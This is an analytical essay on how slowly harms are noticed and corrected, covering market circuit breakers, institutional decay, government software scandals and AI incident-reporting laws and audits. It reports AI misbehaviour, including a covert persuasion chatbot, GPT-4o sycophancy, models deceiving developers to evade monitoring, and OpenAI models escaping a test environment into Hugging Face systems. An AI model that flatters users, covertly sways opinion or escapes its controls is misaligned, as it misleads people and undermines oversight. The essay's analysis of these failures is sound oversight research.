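A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. The one that stopped the E-mini is meant to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are standing instructions many investors leave to sell if the price falls to a certain level. If there are few buyers, each such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. When the exchange's computers detect a chain of these orders that would carry the price outside a set range, they halt trading before the chain can run. For the E-mini in 2010, that range was six index points in either direction, or roughly half a percent.

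During the pause, traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but none executes. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction, as it does at the start of each day, which matches waiting buyers and sellers at a single price. The pause lasted from 5 to 20 seconds, depending on the contract. That is long enough for other programs to send buy orders, but hardly long enough for a person to do much.

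Other circuit breakers are slower and cover more of the market. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a covered stock on all American exchanges for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators have since replaced that rule with price bands that adjust during the day. Exchanges halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading ends for the day.

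All of these rules respond to sudden price movements, so they miss harm that builds up slowly. A stock that lost 2% every day for a month would be down by about a third without triggering any of them. Hundreds of funds could also buy the same assets with borrowed money while prices barely moved or rose, without triggering the rules until they all had to sell. The rules can also miss some fast errors. Knight's trades were spread across 154 stocks, and a 10% move over 45 minutes would not trigger a rule that requires a 10% move within five minutes.

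Trading halts triggered by falling prices cannot stop a bank run, because deposits have no market price and customers can ask for their money at any hour. The nearest equivalents are deposit insurance, which removes the reason to run, and the legal power to close a bank. Closing a bank is a severe measure, and regulators use it only when the bank has already failed.

A pause also can't restore value that assets have really lost. If buyers return after five seconds and find that the assets are worth less than they thought, prices will continue to fall. Traders who expect a halt also have a reason to sell before it begins. SVB's bonds had lost value because interest rates had risen, so a pause would have left its depositors just as worried. A longer pause helps in such a case only if someone uses it to supply money or a guarantee.

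### Observed and projected effects of AI

None of these three events required advanced AI. The 2010 selling program followed a one-line rule, Knight's servers ran obsolete code, and SVB's customers decided for themselves to withdraw their money. When researchers and central banks discuss AI, they are mostly projecting how the same mechanisms would work with faster and more capable participants.

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game-theoretic model, in which each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. They conclude that AI would make crises more severe and also faster, so that one which once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. In a run, each firm gains by being among the first to leave. AI systems can process information sooner, and if they draw on the same data, they may all decide to leave at about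 the same time.

Better information could also calm a panic, since a system that correctly judged a bank to be sound might not withdraw. But a sound bank can still fail if enough depositors leave, so even a well-informed system has to predict what the others will do. If the St. Louis paper is right about SVB, similarity between AI systems may matter more than their speed. Company treasurers who had never met could behave like SVB's close-knit depositors if they all relied on the same one or two models. VoxEU's *How AI can undermine financial stability* lists this risk as "risk monoculture".

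The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) is one of the main official analyses. The legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2025) lists the report's concerns in a summary of the same name: AI in the central decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on a few outside suppliers of AI, and cyberattacks. The warning that attracted most attention was that increasingly autonomous programs might manipulate markets and deliberately cause crises because crises can be profitable (The Guardian, *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, 2025). A safety argument would miss this risk if it assumed that market stress always originates outside the AI system.

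The observed part is much smaller. According to Treasury Today (2025), a survey published in 2024 by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that three quarters of British financial firms already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. The survey counted a firm the same whether it used AI to draft letters or to trade. It therefore measures adoption and offers no evidence about how AI systems would behave in a panic.

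The Bank has begun to look for such evidence. In a letter published in April 2026, it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is using scenario analysis and simulations, and working with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading. The tests will focus on "herding", in which many traders make the same move at once. Simulations can show whether a group of agents would herd under given conditions, but the results depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms use, and firms may change theirs within months.

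If crises do speed up, a rescue like the one after SVB's failure will be much less useful, because officials took about two days to put it together and a run might last only an hour. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* proposes lending facilities that start automatically, and AI systems at the authorities that can communicate directly with those at financial firms. People could know the terms of an automatic facility in advance, so a safety case could name it. But if the Bank of England is right that AI might cause crises for profit, a trading system could also learn what triggers the facility and how to make money from it.

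The designers of an AI trading agent can already rely to some extent on an exchange's trading pause, because the exchange publishes the pause's threshold and length. They would have to limit the claim to sudden price falls in the market the pause covers. For a slow build-up of risk at a bank, the closest thing to a measured response time is the sixteen months at SVB, where the response never arrived.

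## Applying the calculation to institutional decay

*Institutional decay* is a gradual loss of the ability to notice errors, hold decision-makers to account and correct course. Because it takes decades, it would seem to leave far more time to respond than the sixteen months supervisors had to deal with Silicon Valley Bank. The time-allowance formula does allow more time for slow harms, but it requires a measure of how large the harm is, and there is no agreed way to measure decay.

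### Why slow growth doesn't make it easy to catch

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide claims, with a weekly guarantee that at most one decision in 1,000 will break the rules. The guarantee holds every week for five years, and over that time the agency lets most of its case officers go because they rarely find anything to correct. In year six the law changes, and engineers enter the new rule wrongly in both the AI system and the specification that the verifier checks decisions against. The wrong decisions pass the verifier, and hardly anyone at the agency can still recognise them as wrong. The weekly checks didn't detect the loss of expertise because it didn't make any decision wrong in the first five years.

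It is hard to say when this harm began. It may have started with the first redundancy, or when the remaining officers stopped reading files closely. The obvious statistics are ambiguous too, since a fall in appeals might mean that decisions have improved or that claimants have given up. People would also disagree about the cause, and so would want different remedies. A minister might blame budget cuts, while a trade union might blame the software.

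The institution that should correct a harm may itself have weakened. Suppose an audit office at full strength needs two years to find and reverse a fault, and the damage becomes permanent in year 20. The auditors can start as late as year 18. But suppose the fault also weakens the office, so that the time the office needs doubles every five years. If the auditors start in year 10, they need eight years and finish in year 18. If they start in year 12, they need more than ten years and finish too late. The last safe starting date has moved from year 18 to just before year 11, even though the damage becomes permanent no sooner.

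### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It claims that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures even if no AI system set out to take it from them.

They think these systems serve people tolerably well today partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because the systems depend on people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies make. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, so it can't survive if it harms them too much.

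If AI does most of the work, institutions will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and an automated police force would have no officers who might refuse an order. Competition makes this shift hard to resist, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Where markets or governments already reward something harmful, AI systems may also pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

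Using a healthy institution to correct a failing one could weaken the healthy one. For example, voters could ask the government to fix the economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the economy, the state and culture all drift in the same direction, people might end up unable to influence any of them and, in the extreme case, unable to secure food and land.

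Institutional decay would be hard to detect, partly because the economy might be booming. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. They acknowledge that there are often no outside reference points for such figures. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that figures for AI use don't distinguish between uses that give people more power and uses that take it away. For example, knowing that programmers let AI write all their code doesn't tell us whether they have lost control of their work or just have a very good assistant.

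### Would people notice and resist?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* openly assumes that society will respond to gradual harms. It argues that an AI takeover or a coup might be impossible to stop once it was visible, but a gradual problem would give people time to understand it and respond as it developed, with help from powerful AI. It therefore favors leaving most of the work on gradual problems until later.

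The critic also doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI did all the work, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. This points to an extreme concentration of power. The critic guesses that, if AI systems can be made to do what people intend, everyone losing power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people intend. This distinction may not matter much for the response assumption, because if a few hundred people controlled the agencies, courts and media, everyone else would have to hope they wanted to correct the harm.

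One of the paper's co-authors replied in the comments on the same post that property rights and taxes work only if the state enforces them, so the critic's answer relies more heavily on the state. The co-author also pointed out that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. Another commenter objected that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. This is a good objection to calling the process subtle, but it isn't very reassuring, because the kings lost power even though they knew what was happening.

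*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay by a co-author of the paper, describes a pattern in conversations about gradual disempowerment. When people hear that workers may lose economic power, they say the state will redistribute wealth. If the concern is that the state may stop listening, they say culture and democratic institutions will prevent it, and if the concern is culture, they turn to the economy or back to the state. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three safeguards weaken as institutions depend less on people. In the terms of the nursery contract, the responsible party is always another institution, and nobody sets a deadline. The essay also questions leaving the problem to future AI, because companies and governments will build it after weaker systems have already changed their incentives.

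Other critics expect more resistance. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that the paper does not model how likely AI systems are to collude against humans, and predicts "checks and balances forever". AI systems in China and America, for example, seem unlikely to cooperate much. The paper's argument doesn't require collusion, because separate companies following their own incentives would be enough. The post's stronger objection is that if AI is cheap to copy, ownership of it may spread widely, and many people would keep some power.

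Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies reflect on what is happening to them, and that fear of AI could produce mass movements and political conflict before the predicted losses arrive. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances, but mostly to argue that they could fail. Jedlička is right that their paper gives no account of how strong the opposition would be. However, his argument shows only that people would probably react, and a response assumption also requires that they react in time and in a way that helps.

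*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to construct the most convincing version of the scenario, and finds it more plausible than expected. In that version, people come to prefer AI systems that play down the problem, and they treat anyone who warns them as an opponent. There are plenty of warnings, but they don't lead to a response.

### The dispute over democratic decline

Nobody can yet test these predictions about AI, but political scientists have spent years trying to measure a related kind of decay called *democratic backsliding*, the weakening of the institutions that sustain a democracy, usually by its own leaders. Ratings from Freedom House and the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) show a modest global decline in democracy during the decade to 2021. Both sets of ratings rely heavily on expert judgment.

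Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in facts that take little judgment to establish. Leaders usually undermine democracy to stay in power, so if backsliding were widespread, governing parties should be losing fewer elections. The paper found that they have lost at a roughly constant rate since the late 1990s. Leaders who had reached a term limit made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of 234 cases between 2000 and 2018, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail than before, but fewer were being murdered. In 2020, an index combining 12 indicators was close to its highest level ever.

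Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have become stricter, perhaps because the press was paying more attention to backsliding. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are consistently strict or lenient, but it assumes that their standards don't change over time. If all the experts became stricter together, the ratings would fall even if democracy hadn't changed.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom help to run V-Dem, defended the ratings in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). Their measure covers freedom of expression and association as well as elections. Between 2012 and 2022 it fell clearly in 32 countries and rose clearly in 11, with no significant change in more than 100. Censorship and repression of civil society worsened most often, while measures of elections, such as vote buying, were the least likely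 to decline. If the experts had just become more pessimistic in general, the scores should have fallen more evenly. Knutsen and colleagues also checked whether experts had lowered their scores for earlier years. Fewer than 1.4% had changed their scores on any question since 2019, and those who had were not consistently more pessimistic.

They also argued that the objective indicators were too crude to detect the decline. One indicator rates competition for seats in the legislature on a seven-point scale. The lowest five points describe countries where the opposition has no seats, so a government can do a lot of damage before its score falls. A careful autocrat also avoids abuses that are easy to document, such as ballot-box stuffing.

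In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng replied that none of their critics had disputed the election results. They asked why leaders were not staying in power longer if they really had weakened people's rights. They also pointed out that none of the tests for bias looked directly for a shift affecting all experts at once. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* acknowledges the same limitation, although it found that experts who were outspoken about American democracy on Twitter were no more pessimistic than the others.

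More data of the same kind could not settle the argument, because the two sides disagreed about what to measure and how much evidence a claim of decline requires. They also had no independent standard for checking the experts. If expert ratings fall but election results don't, the experts may have become stricter, or they may be seeing a real decline that election results miss. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) tried to connect the two kinds of measure by estimating democracy scores from observable facts. According to Little and Meng, the resulting trend was almost identical to their own, yet Weitzel and colleagues called it evidence of backsliding while describing the changes as tiny and within the margin of error. The dispute had reached philosophers by the time *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (Crasnow, 2025) proposed a new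 account of what "objective" should mean.

The dispute is about the global average. Little and Meng agree that democracy has declined in Hungary and Venezuela, so observers can recognise severe decay in one country. Milder decay takes longer to see. A global trend is hard to discern from one-year changes in V-Dem's data, but comparisons over ten years show more countries declining. Anyone who checked only a year ahead would have missed much of the decline that V-Dem reports. A guarantee that relied on people noticing democratic decline would have to specify an event whose date nobody could dispute, such as a leader staying on past a term limit. It would then miss governments that damage democracy in other ways.

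### How long governments took to correct automated errors

Courts and inquiries have established much clearer dates for three failures of automated systems in government.

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The system sometimes reported that money was missing when it was not. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

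Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, searched for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and often averaged it over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The government then demanded that people repay debts they might not owe.

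In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay years of childcare benefits, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First harm | 1999–2000 | 2015 | About 2005 |
| Early warnings | 2000, from a subpostmaster | 2014, from government lawyers | 2014, from a lawyer for parents; 2017, from the national ombudsman |
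| Official recognition | December 2019, High Court judgment | November 2019, government concession in court | November 2019, report of a government-appointed committee |
| Redress | First convictions overturned in 2020, most of the rest by an Act of Parliament in May 2024 | Refunds from 2020 | Compensation from 2020, still incomplete in 2025 |
| People affected | More than 900 convicted; about 10,000 eligible for compensation by 2025 | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 |
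| Use of AI | None | None | A self-learning risk model from 2013 |

Official recognition took about 20 years for Horizon, four for Robodebt and 14 in the Netherlands. People closer to the problem noticed much sooner. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls in 2000, and the Post Office ended his contract three years later. Before Robodebt sent out any demands, Australian government lawyers warned that its method of averaging income would be unlawful. Detection latency was therefore short, or even negative, if one counts the first people who understood the problem. Most of the delay came afterwards, while organisations that had caused the harm rejected or ignored the warnings.

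The bodies that should have corrected these harms often made them worse. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and its supplier held most of that evidence. An Australian tribunal began ruling against debts raised under Robodebt in 2017. An appeal would have risked a binding judgment. The department did not appeal and kept applying the same method to other people. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the tax authority's harsh approach for years, until October 2019.

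Robodebt was probably exposed sooner than Horizon because it harmed so many people at once. The department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to about 20,000 a week, and newspapers were reporting many complaints within months. Horizon led to roughly one conviction a week, spread across thousands of branches, and many subpostmasters recalled being told that nobody else was having problems. A harm that grows slowly may therefore be harder to recognise because each case seems isolated.

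Repairing the harm also took longer than stopping it. The Post Office had largely stopped these prosecutions by 2015, which gives a response latency of about 15 years from Bates's first report. Many people waited another nine years for Parliament to clear them, and some died before then.

These three cases are a biased sample. People remember them because the errors lasted so long, and an agency that corrects a faulty formula within a week doesn't get a public inquiry. On the other hand, the sample leaves out errors that nobody has exposed. We therefore can't estimate a failure rate from these cases, but they show that correction can take decades in a wealthy democracy with independent courts and a free press.

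These cases also provide only limited evidence about AI. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and Robodebt used simple arithmetic. In the Netherlands, a risk model that learned from past cases helped choose which applications officials checked, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But strict laws, fraud investigators and the courts caused much of the harm, and some of the harm occurred before the model was in use.

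### Detecting a one-point shift in opinion

People correct governments partly through public opinion, so an AI system that quietly changed it could weaken later responses to other harms. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A chatbot that hid its purpose might have a smaller effect. Suppose such a chatbot argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and had moved opinion by one percentage point after eight weeks.

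A shift that small would be very hard to detect from outside. Researchers could ask a yes-or-no question of two groups, one of which had used the covert chatbot. If opinion is evenly divided, the number of people they need in each group is approximately:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / shift²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm (the significance level) to 5%. The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real shift of the stated size (the power of the test) at 80%. The formula gives about 39,000 people in each group for a shift of one point, or 0.01, and about 390 for a shift of ten points.

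Opinion polls often survey about 1,000 people. Comparing two polls of that size would detect a one-point shift only about 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would indicate a shift when nothing had changed. The comparison could reliably detect a shift of about six points, but if the chatbot continued to add one point every eight weeks, opinion would take almost a year to move that far. A one-point shift towards one of two candidates changes the margin between them by two points, which is enough to decide a close election.

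Even two polls of 39,000 people would not show what caused a change in opinion, because opinion changes for many reasons. An experiment can isolate the chatbot's effect only because researchers randomly assign each person a version. If most of the population used the same chatbot, there might be no comparable group who had avoided it.

An auditor could detect the persuasion much more easily by examining the chatbot. The chatbot would argue against users' views whenever the policy came up, so a few dozen test conversations about it, with testers posing as supporters and opponents, would probably reveal the pattern. The auditor would need access to the version the public uses and would have to think of testing that particular policy.

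## How quickly AI incidents are noticed, reported and corrected today

Few people test an AI system thoroughly. Most people who might notice a fault see only their own conversations with the system, news stories or what the company reports. Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set deadlines for reporting serious AI failures, ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. These deadlines start when a company learns of a problem, so they don't limit how long a harm can go unnoticed.

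### Who notices

The companies that run AI systems see more of what those systems do than anyone else. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes three layers of automatic monitoring. Fast filters screen prompts and answers during a conversation. Slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flagged, and others periodically search the accumulated logs for failures the filters can't detect.

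Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These incidents include failures that customers notice quickly because their own work stops. The figure covers only incidents that people or monitors detected, so it doesn't show how many less obvious harms both missed.

Some harms, such as a tenant-screening program wrongly rejecting an applicant, never show up in the developer's data. Someone has to work out that the program was at fault and complain, perhaps to the landlord, who may not know which company built the model. The evidence is often split among the developer, a cloud provider and the business that uses the product, so none of them can see all of it.

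Public databases collect some of these complaints. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches news media for reports of harm. Both help researchers learn from past failures, but the cases they take from the press are already public.

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign it must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users a clear way to report problems. A developer might therefore learn of a harm from a database entry based on a newspaper report, which was in turn based on the victim's account, and each step adds to the delay in detecting the harm.

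Many governments have no settled way of receiving reports of AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of information about incidents and threats as the second-highest priority in AI security, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage.

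### What the legal deadlines measure

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems within 2, 10 or 15 days | Probably little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | In use by companies that signed it |
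| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Audits begin in 2028 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and most other serious incidents within 15 days. It must report sooner if it establishes a likely link between the AI system and the harm. Each deadline runs from the day the system's supplier, or in some cases the company using it, "becomes aware" of the incident.

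The reporting deadlines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act also run from when a developer discovers an incident or determines that one has occurred. Under the code of practice, the 15-day limit for reporting serious harm to someone's health runs from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. That may be much later than when the company learns of the harm.

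If a fault begins injuring people in January and the developer discovers it in October, reporting it within 24 hours meets even California's deadline, although the harm has gone on for nine months. A less attentive developer might discover the fault a year later and still comply. Reporting laws can also discourage companies from looking for faults, since they have nothing to report until they find one. The code partly remedies this by requiring developers to monitor outside sources.

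The definition of an incident can delay the report further. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened. If a similar rule covered the nursery AI, the switch to an infected supplier in week 1 would not count as an incident. The reporting period could not start until trees began to die in week 13, so it would be legal to report nothing for the first twelve weeks.

California's definition is broader in one respect. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such deception even if nobody has been hurt. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an AI agent that escaped and copied private data might not qualify. New York has adopted California's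 definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. An earlier version of the New York bill tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Reporting a harm also doesn't stop it. Article 73 gives the authority seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures, so up to 22 days can pass between the company becoming aware of the harm and the first official measure. A harm that doubled every five days would grow about 21-fold in that time. Some cases could take much longer. Under the amended AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a national authority can ask the EU's AI Office to investigate certain systems that it suspects of breaking the rules. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

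### Which rules apply now

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires incident reports only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to most such systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The EU did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but the reporting duty has little effect until the classification rules apply. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing about the provisional agreement on the postponement, listed incident reporting among the delayed duties.

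The authorities were not ready either. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September but had still not issued the final version by late July 2026. Several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise certain AI systems.

The duties for the largest general-purpose models did not change, as the National Law Review points out. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice sets specific deadlines for this, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*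 (2026).

In the United States, the two other state laws are close to taking effect. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that they will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

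### How long an audit takes to find a problem

Unlike a reporting deadline, an annual audit doesn't depend on the company noticing a problem. The delay in finding one depends on how often auditors come and how much they miss.

Suppose auditors come every A months and have a probability p of catching a given problem on each visit. A problem that begins at a random moment exists for A/2 months, on average, before the next audit. If each audit is an independent chance to catch it, the auditors need 1/p visits on average, and every visit after the first adds another A months. The average delay is therefore:

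mean delay = A/2 + A × (1/p − 1) = A × (1/p − 1/2)

With annual audits that catch a problem half the time, this is 12 × (2 − 0.5), or 18 months.

| Chance of catching the problem at each audit | Annual audits | Quarterly audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 4.5 months |
| 20% | 54 months | 13.5 months |

Even if an annual audit catches every problem, a problem goes undetected for six months on average. If each audit catches only half of the remaining problems, one in eight is still undetected after three years. Auditors then need time to write up a finding, and the company needs time to act on it.

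The formula is too optimistic if auditors repeat the same tests. Suppose their checklist always reveals one half of all problems and never the other. It would still have a 50% chance of catching a new problem, but auditors would find the problems on the checklist after six months on average and would never find the rest. Changing the tests or the auditors would give them a new chance to find those problems. An audit that mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety plan could similarly miss any harm that the plan doesn't mention.

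When a harm grows over time, rare long delays in detecting it matter more than the average delay. Suppose each annual audit catches half of the remaining problems, and the harm from an undetected problem doubles every year. A problem that takes one more year to find is then half as likely but twice as large, so each extra year adds the same amount to the expected harm at detection, and only the number of potential victims limits the total. The same limit applies whenever the harm grows between audits by a factor of 1/(1 − p) or more, where p is the share of remaining problems that each audit catches. If audits caught 90% of problems, the expected harm would stay finite even with unlimited potential victims, as long as the harm grew less than tenfold between audits.

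### A correction in days and one in years

In April 2025, OpenAI corrected a faulty ChatGPT update within a week. The update had made GPT-4o, then the default model, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), gives the dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
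| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions that night |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Detection took about three days and the response about two. The problem was easy to detect because users could see the flattery in a single conversation, and many posted examples online. Correcting it was also easy, since one company controlled the model, knew exactly what it had changed and still had the old version.

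Even so, the update reached most of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users before anyone stopped it. Some expert testers had told OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, just as lawyers had warned about Robodebt before it caused harm. OpenAI went ahead because its test results and a trial with users looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

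Correction has been much slower for companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend, romantic partner or fictional character.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people |
| March 2023 | The Belgian newspaper La Libre reports the suicide of a man who had talked for weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai |
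| February 2024 | A 14-year-old in Florida dies by suicide after months of using Character.AI |
| October 2024 | His mother sues the company |
| September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to provide information about the effects of their chatbots on children |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
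| November 2025 | New York's companion chatbot law takes effect |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect |

New York's law took effect about two years and seven months after the Belgian report. Both state laws require companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. It is hard to establish how much chatbots contributed to any particular death, because people already in distress may be more likely to seek them out. That uncertainty is one reason for the delay, since a regulator can hardly order a remedy for a harm it is not sure about.

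Each message from a companion chatbot can look harmless, so a filter that checks messages one at a time may flag nothing. The damage may develop over months of private conversation and show up mainly in the user's life outside the app. There was also no single faulty update to withdraw. Italy's regulator acted early, but only against one company and under data protection law, and other companion apps continued to grow.

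Carrying out a remedy took much less time than deciding on one. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s within a month of announcing the change. If it had decided to do this when the Florida lawsuit was filed, the restriction could have been in place about a year earlier.

Regulators can still be establishing the facts months after an incident, even when the company has reported it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the EU's AI Office, and the independent evaluator METR published an investigation on 26 August. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many there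 had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. An open letter that Uuk summarises calls for the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations.

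### Why there is no reliable average

These cases can't provide a typical response time, and the incident databases can't yet either. The Commission's reporting template has fields for the dates when an incident started, was detected and ended, which would be enough to calculate both latencies. But Sidhu and colleagues found that the template doesn't formally define those dates. The end could be when the company fixed the system, when the harm stopped or when someone repaired the damage. In the Horizon scandal, most victims had their names cleared nine years after the prosecutions ended.

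It is also unclear what counts as one incident. A faulty model might harm 1,000 people through 50 apps, and a database could record this as one incident, 50 or 1,000. This choice can change the median correction time. Suppose the large failure took three years to correct, and the database also contains 99 small faults that companies fixed within a day. The median is at most a day if the large failure counts as one incident, but three years if it counts as 1,000.

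Near misses would provide earlier evidence. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically because the conditions behind a near miss may later cause an accident. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, but the EU's definition excludes them. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, partly because many small harms can add up to a serious one, though this would give the authorities far more reports to read.

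Investigators may struggle to work out when a harm began even after someone reports it. They need records of what users asked, what an AI agent did and which permissions or safeguards had changed. Companies may not keep all of these records, and AI agents' memory systems may not preserve enough to trace a decision. More records make tracing easier but put users' privacy at risk, since attackers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Article 73 protects some of the evidence by requiring a company to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause.

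The databases are also hard to search for patterns. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some based on the cause of a failure and others on the harm, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. Even with better classification, the database would still lack the incidents nobody noticed, so an average detection time calculated from it would probably be too short.

### How AI changes the work of detection

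AI can read far more than human reviewers can. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. A monitor that flags 99% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest will produce about 99 correct alerts and 100,000 false alarms. If a reviewer can check 200 alerts a day, the company needs about 500 reviewers. If an AI system screens the alerts first, dismissing 99% of the false alarms and keeping 90% of the correct alerts, about 1,090 remain, which six people can check. But the company then misses about 11 harmful conversations a day instead of one.

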